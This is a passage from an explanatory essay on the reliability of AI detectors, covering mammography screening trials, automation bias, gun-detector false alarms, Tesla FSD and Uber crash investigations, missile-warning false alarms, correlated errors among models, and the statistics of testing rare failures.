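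It also recalled 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's requirement that recall should not be meaningfully worse. The positive predictive value held steady because recalls and cancers rose by nearly the same proportion, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The additional cancers may have come from the AI support that radiologists had on the remaining scans, so they don't prove that clearing the others was harmless. The program also selected scans by their risk rather than by its uncertainty about that risk, so the trial didn't test selection by uncertainty.

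In MASAI, the largest completed trial, a radiologist read every scan. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to an AI-supported strategy in which one radiologist read low-risk scans and two read high-risk ones. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers are an especially useful measure because they include tumours that both the software and the radiologists missed. The difference in interval cancer rates could easily be due to chance, but the trial established that the AI strategy was not meaningfully worse.

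MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention a scan gets, but not for removing that attention altogether. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports a statement by the trial's first author that the results do not support replacing professionals. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists, which matters because accuracy varies widely between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, but estimated that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A hospital therefore can't adopt the Utrecht thresholds without testing them on its own patients. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast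 cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### What a reviewer needs

Screening suits human review unusually well. A mammogram doesn't change while a radiologist looks at it, nobody has to act within seconds, and a wrong recall leads to more tests instead of an armed response. Other uses of detectors lack some of these advantages.

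Reviewers need the authority to stop the response to an alert, as well as the judgement to assess it. At Kenwood High School, staff cancelled the alert within minutes, but police still came because the principal had separately reported it. A cancellation has to stop every action the alert triggered, including actions by people who have already been told about it.

Human reviewers also need information that the detector didn't have. In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes identified a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes employs people to check each image before it sends an alert, and they approved this one. The student was wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day and carried the clarinet like a rifle. The company told The Washington Post that it did not consider the alert an error.

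The company's view is defensible if the reviewer's job is to pass on anything that might be a gun. But then human review can't be expected to remove lookalikes, which are the false alarms a detector produces most confidently. A person who would almost never mistake a clarinet for a gun in an ordinary photograph may do so quite often among images a detector has selected because they look like guns. Someone at the school who knew about the costumes could probably have recognised the false alarm at once.

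The number of alerts also has to be manageable. Baltimore City's school scanners produce about 4,200 alerts each morning, and spending just 20 seconds on each would take staff more than 23 hours in total. Adding reviewers or reviewing faster would handle the load, but hurried reviewers are more likely to approve whatever the machine outputs.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

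| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct, but it more than doubled the chance that a radiologist would resist a wrong one. Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably overstates the danger to patients, because choosing a neighbouring grade is a smaller mistake than missing a cancer. But the radiologists knew they were in a study, and real reviewers late in a shift may be less careful.

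People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's advice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has seen thousands of harmless alerts is in a similar position to the volunteers in the 1% condition, but with even rarer targets.

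Two changes to the review process can reduce both effects. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the detector's score, so that the score can't influence it. Supervisors can also mix in test images with known answers, as airports do by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Reviewers then see targets more often, and supervisors can measure how often each reviewer misses one. Both changes add work, which is an objection when the AI system was meant to save it.

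### When nobody can take over in time

Human review is hardest in driver assistance, where the reviewer is the driver. While Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes, the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software that is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. This software is in effect FSD's way of abstaining, because it should warn the driver when that view is no longer reliable.

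The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into that software in October 2024. Its closing summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The summary also describes other crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A rule triggered by low-confidence detections would not have helped when FSD never detected the vehicle, so any warning would have had to come from recognising the poor visibility.

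Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector in June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera signals eliminates degradation from glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which vehicles.

In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which NHTSA (2026) estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The latest official step is a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA states that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's ability to detect hazards was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow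 and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as ongoing.

The defect remains an allegation. We can't calculate the degradation detector's failure rate from nine crashes, because that count leaves out every drive on which the detector worked. NHTSA has asked for the missing figures, including miles driven with FSD, counts of correct and false detections of poor visibility, and the confidence threshold for each alert. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

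A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 30 metres every second. If the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car covers 90 metres before it starts to slow. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 64 metres to stop. A warning must therefore come at least 154 metres before a stationary vehicle for the car to stop in time. In fog with 80 metres of visibility, a system that waits until the vehicle is visible will warn the driver too late.

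A car can't rely on deferral alone in such conditions, but it can slow down as soon as its view gets worse. At 72 kilometres an hour, the same driver needs only about 89 metres. However, a car that slows for fog that isn't there brakes needlessly and can be hit from behind. NHTSA also asks Tesla whether changes meant to reduce false braking led the system to miss more cases of poor visibility.

Drivers may also become less attentive as the system improves. If FSD needs help once in a thousand drives, a driver can get used to looking away during the other 999. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the release notes for a version that began reaching drivers in November list "decreasing strictness" of driver monitoring in higher-speed profiles. Tesla also claims large safety improvements in the notes. Even if those claims are right, looser monitoring makes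 drivers less likely to be ready for the remaining failures.

### Whether a reviewer makes overconfidence tolerable

Suppliers often argue that overconfident scores do little harm if a person makes the final decision. This argument is most convincing when a person sees every case. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan and could still find a cancer in one that the AI model had confidently rated as low risk. A poorly calibrated model would have wasted some of the radiologists' attention, but it could not have cleared a patient by itself.

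The argument is much weaker for systems that save work by deferring only uncertain cases, because reviewers never see the errors made with high confidence. In the example of 10,000 cases, when most of the errors were confident, even perfect reviewers would have left 180 of the 200 errors uncorrected. Reviewers of a gun detector's alerts can likewise cancel a false alert, but they never receive the image of a gun that the detector missed with high confidence.

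Having people review everything would close this gap, but the score would still influence the reviewers. If they corrected the model's 200 errors at the same rate that radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions, very experienced reviewers would leave 109 errors uncorrected and inexperienced ones would leave 160. These figures are only illustrative, since the experiment used a different task. Still, an overconfident score makes it harder for reviewers to correct the model when it is wrong.

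A remedy that takes less work is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases, without telling them which cases these are. If they checked 1% of the 9,000 cases that the model handled without review, they would find about two of the 180 errors on average. That would hardly reduce the error rate, but after ten such batches they would have found about 18 errors in 900 cases. The engineers would then know that roughly 2% of the model's confident answers were wrong, and could raise the confidence threshold or have people review all of its decisions.

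## Independent confirmation by other sensors, models and frames

People can check only a sample of a detector's confident answers, but a second sensor or model can check all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other:

$$P(A \mid B) = P(A), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B).$$

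$A$ and $B$ are the events that the first and second detectors, respectively, raise a false alarm on the same target-free input. Only the detectors' errors need to be independent, since their correct alerts will naturally coincide when both respond to real targets.

### What a shared cause costs

Suppose each of two detectors raises a false alarm once in 1,000 target-free inputs. If their errors are independent, both raise one on the same input once in a million. Now suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that fools both detectors, such as an umbrella held like a rifle. Shared causes alone then produce a double false alarm once in 10,000 inputs, 100 times as often. With $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ for the share that have a shared cause,

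$$P(\text{both raise a false alarm}) \approx \beta f + (1-\beta)^2 f^2.$$

The first term accounts for nearly all of the result here. A third detector would barely reduce it if the same causes made that detector err too. The table compares four rules for raising an alert, assuming that each detector also misses 5% of targets and that the misses are independent.

| Rule for an alert | False alarms per million, independent | False alarms per million, one in ten shared | Targets missed |
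|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Either of two | 1,999 | 1,899 | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 1 | 101 | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 3 | 102 | 0.7% |

Suppose one input in a million contains a gun, and the system alerts only when both detectors report one. Nearly half the alerts are correct if the detectors' errors are independent, but fewer than 1% are correct if the detectors share one false alarm in ten. In either case, requiring both detectors to agree nearly doubles the number of missed guns.

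### Four kinds of confirmation

| Check | False detections it removes | False detections it leaves | Misses and delays it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor based on different physics | Projected pictures, glare, reflections | Solid objects with the wrong label | Targets only one sensor can detect; the wait for the slower sensor |
| A different model | Errors peculiar to one network | Lookalikes that fool both networks | Targets that either model misses |
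| Persistence over several frames | Brief flickers | Objects that look wrong for as long as they are in view | Targets seen only briefly; the time needed to collect frames |
| Size, depth and motion | Boxes with impossible dimensions or movements | Lookalikes of a plausible size | Targets that are partly hidden or move unusually |

A second sensor helps only if the software requires it to confirm the detection. The Tesla, for example, had radar but still slowed for a projected image of a pedestrian.

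A persistence check delays detection. If a camera takes ten frames a second and the software requires a pedestrian in five consecutive frames, it reports the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the first detection. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 6 metres in that time. The check can also miss real pedestrians. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of frames, independently, it finds them in five given frames only 59% of the time. Requiring any three of five frames raises this to 99%, and a random false detection that appears in 1% of frames passes only about once in 100,000 groups of five. But the check is less effective against errors that last for several frames. A crisp bag that looks like a gun in one frame usually looks like one in the next, and the false stop sign that appeared in an advertisement for half a second would have filled about five frames at this frame rate.

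A size check uses the fact that distant objects look smaller:

$$\text{height in pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length in pixels} \times \text{real height}}{\text{distance}}.$$

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels high at a distance of 20 metres. If an object appears 85 pixels high but LiDAR measures it at only 5 metres, it is about 43 centimetres tall and is more likely to be a picture or a toy. A rule that rejected every "pedestrian" shorter than a metre would remove such errors, but also toddlers, people lying in the road and adults visible only from the waist up.

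### False alarms of a missile attack

Missile warning shows how confirmation by a sensor that relies on different physics can help and where it can fail. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off similar infrared light, but they don't show up on radar as approaching missiles. The military calls this use of two physical effects dual phenomenology.

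The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also detected many harmless events. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about these detections or about changes to the sensors, and 78 about detections of possible threats to North America. From the start of 1979 until the senators' report, only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. One was a radar detection of an old rocket body falling out of orbit, one was a Soviet training launch, and two began inside the warning system's own computers.

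On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data entered the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian defence command. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs after a warning of a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false. Having two kinds of sensor could not prevent this false alarm, because the false data entered the system after the sensors.

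On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in communications equipment began putting random 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. SAC ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, says duty officers suspected an error from the beginning because their screens also showed direct reports from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. Hart and Goldwater add two other clues: the numbers followed no pattern expected of an attack, and different command posts received different numbers.

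The officers recognised the error because the sensor data also reached them by a route that bypassed the faulty chip. NORAD then added software to catch a repeat, but the same fault caused another alert on 6 June. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American missile launch, followed by reports of four more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. The four later reports came from the same satellite system and could have had the same cause, so they did not independently confirm the first. Petrov judged the warning false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles. Ground radar, which would have detected incoming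 missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov checked the warning against the expected size of an attack. He was right in 1983, but the same check would have rejected a real attack with only a few missiles. Radar is better evidence, but waiting for it uses up part of the time available to respond. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine can take much less.

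The United States has required less evidence for steps that can be reversed. Strategic Air Command started bombers' engines on an unconfirmed warning because bombers on the ground might not survive a real attack and the engines could be shut down again. For retaliation, the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a requirement that two different information sources confirm an incoming missile. It also warns that China's developing early-warning posture creates more opportunities for escalation through false signals and technical faults.

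An AI model could weaken this safeguard even if both sensors worked perfectly. If one neural network combined the satellite and radar data into a single score, an error in that network would affect everything the officers saw, much as the simulated data did in 1979. Officers would need separate access to each sensor's reports, and the second source would have to be able to show when the network was wrong.

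### The Tempe crash

A defence against false alarms contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later.

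| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
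| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a person steadily crossing the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software had tracked her for over four seconds before it predicted a collision. A persistence check that followed the object regardless of its label would have preserved the evidence that she was moving into the car's lane.

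When the software recognised the emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the delay. The software then did not brake hard, because its rules allowed maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour. If the car had braked at its permitted limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency, and had reached that limit instantly, it would have been travelling at about 18 miles per hour at the same point.

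The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the pause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator was supposed to provide the confirmation during the pause, but the software did not alert her when it began.

Requiring every sensor to agree would have delayed detection further, because Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after radar had detected her. A safer design accepts one sensor's detection as enough to establish that something is in the road, and uses the others to help identify it.

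The car also had a second detector in Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

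Uber later removed the pause, kept an object's history when its label changed and left Volvo's braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash, so the result is weak evidence about false braking at higher speeds.

### Separately written programs that failed together

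Duplicate parts make hardware more reliable because they tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this does not automatically hold for software, where faults come from the design. Engineers had nevertheless proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write $N$ programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output.

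Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether radar reflections came from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

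The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

More than one programmer forgot that the angle between three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Because of this shared mistake, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, each time on a test that the first also failed. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together less than once in 100 million tests.

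The programmers had not copied one another, so some parts of the problem were probably just harder than others. This alone is enough to destroy independence. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a separately built detector fails on input $x$. Even if two detectors fail independently on each particular input, the overall chance that both fail is

$$E[p(x)^2] = \bigl(E[p(x)]\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}(p(x)).$$

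Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and never cause an error, while on the other 1% each detector independently errs 10% of the time. Each detector then errs on one input in 1,000, but both err on the same input once in 10,000, as in the example with a shared cause.

Knight and Leveson objected to calculations that assumed versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Their result applies to one small program, and they suggested that more versions might still achieve the required reliability if engineers allowed for shared failures.

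### Shared errors among neural networks

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has returned now that language models can write programs cheaply. But the models may share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of benchmark results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, at least about double the baseline rates. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

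*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved, even after allowing for the chance agreement that comes with higher accuracy. Its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity in those mistakes. Across tables, images and text, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models (2025)* found that similar architectures tended to produce similar errors.

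These results come mostly from language models, so they don't measure how often two gun detectors would mistake the same umbrella for a gun. Detectors also answer a yes-or-no question, so two that both wrongly answer "gun" always agree, whereas two language models that are both wrong can still reveal a problem by choosing different answers.

Buying detectors from two suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors, especially if both suppliers trained on the same public images. Copies of one network in a deep ensemble have even more in common. Different training data and sensors should help, but engineers have to measure the shared errors to know how much.

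### The Cumulative Consensus Score

Agreement can also help engineers monitor a detector after release, when nobody has labelled the images. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) make nine versions of each image, with small changes to brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness or colour. The objects stay in the same places, so a good detector should draw nearly the same boxes every time.

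For each pair of versions, the method matches the boxes one to one and ignores overlaps of 0.5 or less. The pair's score is the average overlap of the matched boxes, or zero if none match. The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) is the average score over all pairs. In an example with three versions, the first and second score 0.58 because their matched boxes overlap by 0.5625 and 0.6. The second and third score 0.59, and the first and third score zero because their only overlap is 0.47. The CCS is (0.58 + 0.59 + 0)/3, or 0.39.

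Manoharan and colleagues used CCS to choose the better of two detectors on each of 1,000 driving images, then checked the choices against human labels. For their main pair of detectors, CCS led to the same choice as F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on 95% of the images they kept. Choosing the detector with the higher average confidence matched F1's choice on only 55%, little better than chance.

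The abstract reports over 90% agreement with three label-based measures, but the detailed results range from 62% to 95% across four pairs of detectors. They also cover only the 13% to 26% of images on which both CCS and the label-based measure showed a clear difference. The researchers needed labels to decide which differences were clear, so an engineer without labels could not reproduce the procedure. Processing nine versions took about a quarter of a second per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is acceptable for monitoring but slow for emergency braking.

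A stable detector can still be wrong. In the study's simplified theory, a detector is correct on each version with probability $p$, and two versions agree if it is correct on both or wrong on both. The expected score is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which gives 0.82 for a detector that is right 90% of the time and also for one that is right 10% of the time. The theory therefore assumes that the detectors are right more than half the time. The actual method avoids rewarding a detector for repeatedly finding nothing, because two versions without boxes score zero. But this creates another problem for rare targets. A gun detector that correctly draws no box in an empty corridor gets a CCS of zero, while one that draws the same false box around a crisp bag in all nine versions gets a perfect 1.

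CCS also compares only the positions of boxes, so consistently labelling a horse "pedestrian" does not lower the score. CCS does not fully count disappearing objects either. If one version has boxes around two pedestrians and another has a box around only one of them, the score for that pair of versions depends only on the pedestrian boxed in both.

Disagreement between sensors, models or frames helps engineers choose which images people should label, but engineers also need labels for some images on which all of them agree, because all of them can make the same error. To check for shared false alarms, engineers can run two detectors on footage known to contain no targets. If each detector raises a false alarm in one scene per 1,000, and one in ten of those alarms has a shared cause, they would expect both detectors to raise a false alarm in about ten of 100,000 varied scenes. If the errors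 were independent, this would most likely happen in none of them.

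## How much testing can show that a detector is reliable enough

A test on 100,000 target-free scenes will probably reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 scenes, but not one that occurs once in a billion. The rarity of the errors a test can rule out depends mainly on its number of independent trials. The most critical uses need far more trials than anyone can run before release.

### The rule of three

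Suppose a detector fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. After a flawless test, the usual 95% standard rules out any $p$ that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the rule of three:

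$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector finds the gun in all 300 test images, its miss rate could still be as high as 1%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about $3/n$ for $n$ test images with no misses. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ with one miss and $6.3/n$ with two.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. If the target is a miss rate below 1% and the tester has 300 images, a single miss means failure. A detector that misses 0.5% of guns, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a miss rate nearly 30 times lower than the target.

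### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This makes the target seem less extreme, especially as an aircraft has many critical systems. The target formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks.

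By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

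Testers can run recorded images through a detector faster than they arrive in use, which helps most when inputs are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A program that reads a few hundred mammograms a day is much closer to this case than a car's detector, which processes many frames a second. But testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. With mammograms, this can take years because some cancers appear only later.

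Extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. On that trend, the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

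Redundant programs do not avoid the problem either, because someone has to show that they rarely fail together. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers could wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

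Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. We would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

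### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, that fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

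A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, asked why the calculation assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, another of Kalra and Paddock's estimates. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but a fleet of that size is no longer a test before release, and the public would be sharing the road with cars whose safety was still unproven.

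Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has since driven some of that distance. By March 2026 its cars had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 50 expected from Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, although it comes from Waymo's own analysis of crashes it reports to the regulator. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

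The results for Atlanta show why a record without failures can mislead. Waymo had no serious crashes there in 5.4 million miles, which its page presents as a 100% reduction. But the rule of three gives an upper bound on the serious-crash rate of 0.56 per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark of 0.23. A fleet that crashed at the benchmark rate would have had about a 29% chance of no serious crashes over the same distance.

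Crash records also reflect the performance of the whole car, not just the detector. A detector may miss a pedestrian in several frames without causing a crash, because another sensor responds or the pedestrian stays on the pavement. A low crash rate therefore does not show that the detector's scores are accurate.

### Checking a score of 0.9999

To show that detections scored 0.9999 are wrong at most once in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 detections with that score and no errors among them. A perfectly calibrated detector would average three errors in 30,000 such detections, so it would pass only 5% of the time.

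Measuring the error rate takes many more detections. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 96 errors, or about 960,000 detections at that score if one in 10,000 is wrong. A test with 100,000 detections would be enough to distinguish that rate from one in 1,000, because it would contain about 10 errors at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one.

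The expected calibration error can hide a tenfold difference in error rate. If detections scored 0.9999 are right 99.9% of the time, the gap between score and accuracy is only 0.09 percentage points, which most researchers would consider excellent. But a system that acts on these detections without review would make ten times as many mistakes as the scores imply.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the detector. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one correct detection in 1,000 as false. Among 30,000 detections, they would add about 30 apparent errors to the three real ones. Checking those 33 cases again would take little work and remove most of the reviewers' mistakes, just as removing known objects from the faulty out-of-distribution test images corrected the count of hallucinations. But rechecking only the apparent errors would miss false detections that reviewers had marked as correct,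 such as a clarinet that both the detector and the reviewer took for a gun.

Detections of rare targets are hard to collect. If the score is accurate, nearly all of the 30,000 detections must show real guns. A school district whose cameras caught one gun a month would need 2,500 years to collect them. A supplier could photograph actors carrying guns, but staged images would not show how often detections scored 0.9999 are correct at the school's base rate. The same shortage limits conformal methods, which need at least 9,999 examples for an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

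### Why passing a test is not enough

The case against relying on tests before release has four premises:

1. The most harmful failures are rare, so a test of affordable size contains few or none.
2. The world changes, so past results may not hold.
3. An update makes a new model, which may fail where the old one did not.
4. The test set leaves out situations that nobody thought of.

The rarity of failures limits what testing can show only when the required failure rate is very low. A hospital can check whether a program misses more than 10% of tumours with a few hundred confirmed cases. The argument shows that some claims of reliability go beyond the evidence, but not that any particular detector is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that American telephone switches, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers knew this from years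 of records on many switches in use.

Even modest claims about reliability can weaken when conditions change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini explains that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's record comes from particular cities, and analysts caution that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). That record would be weaker evidence of safety on a snowy country road.

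Software updates limit how much evidence can accumulate about each version. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day at 25 miles per hour and receive new software every 30 days, each version covers 7.5 million miles, far short of 275 million. Waymo combines the results from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too little data for each. This is reasonable for measuring the programme as a whole, but a new version could still be worse than the average. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. The concern is greater for a neural network, because retraining it on horses can also change how it responds to pedestrians.

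More tests of the same kind cannot make up for situations the tests leave out. Suppose a detector passes 3 million trials, which seems to limit its failure rate to one in a million. If one real scene in 100,000 is of a kind the test set lacks, and the detector always fails on that kind, its true failure rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the apparent limit. A test designer could easily leave out a scene such as a student in a military costume carrying a clarinet like a rifle.

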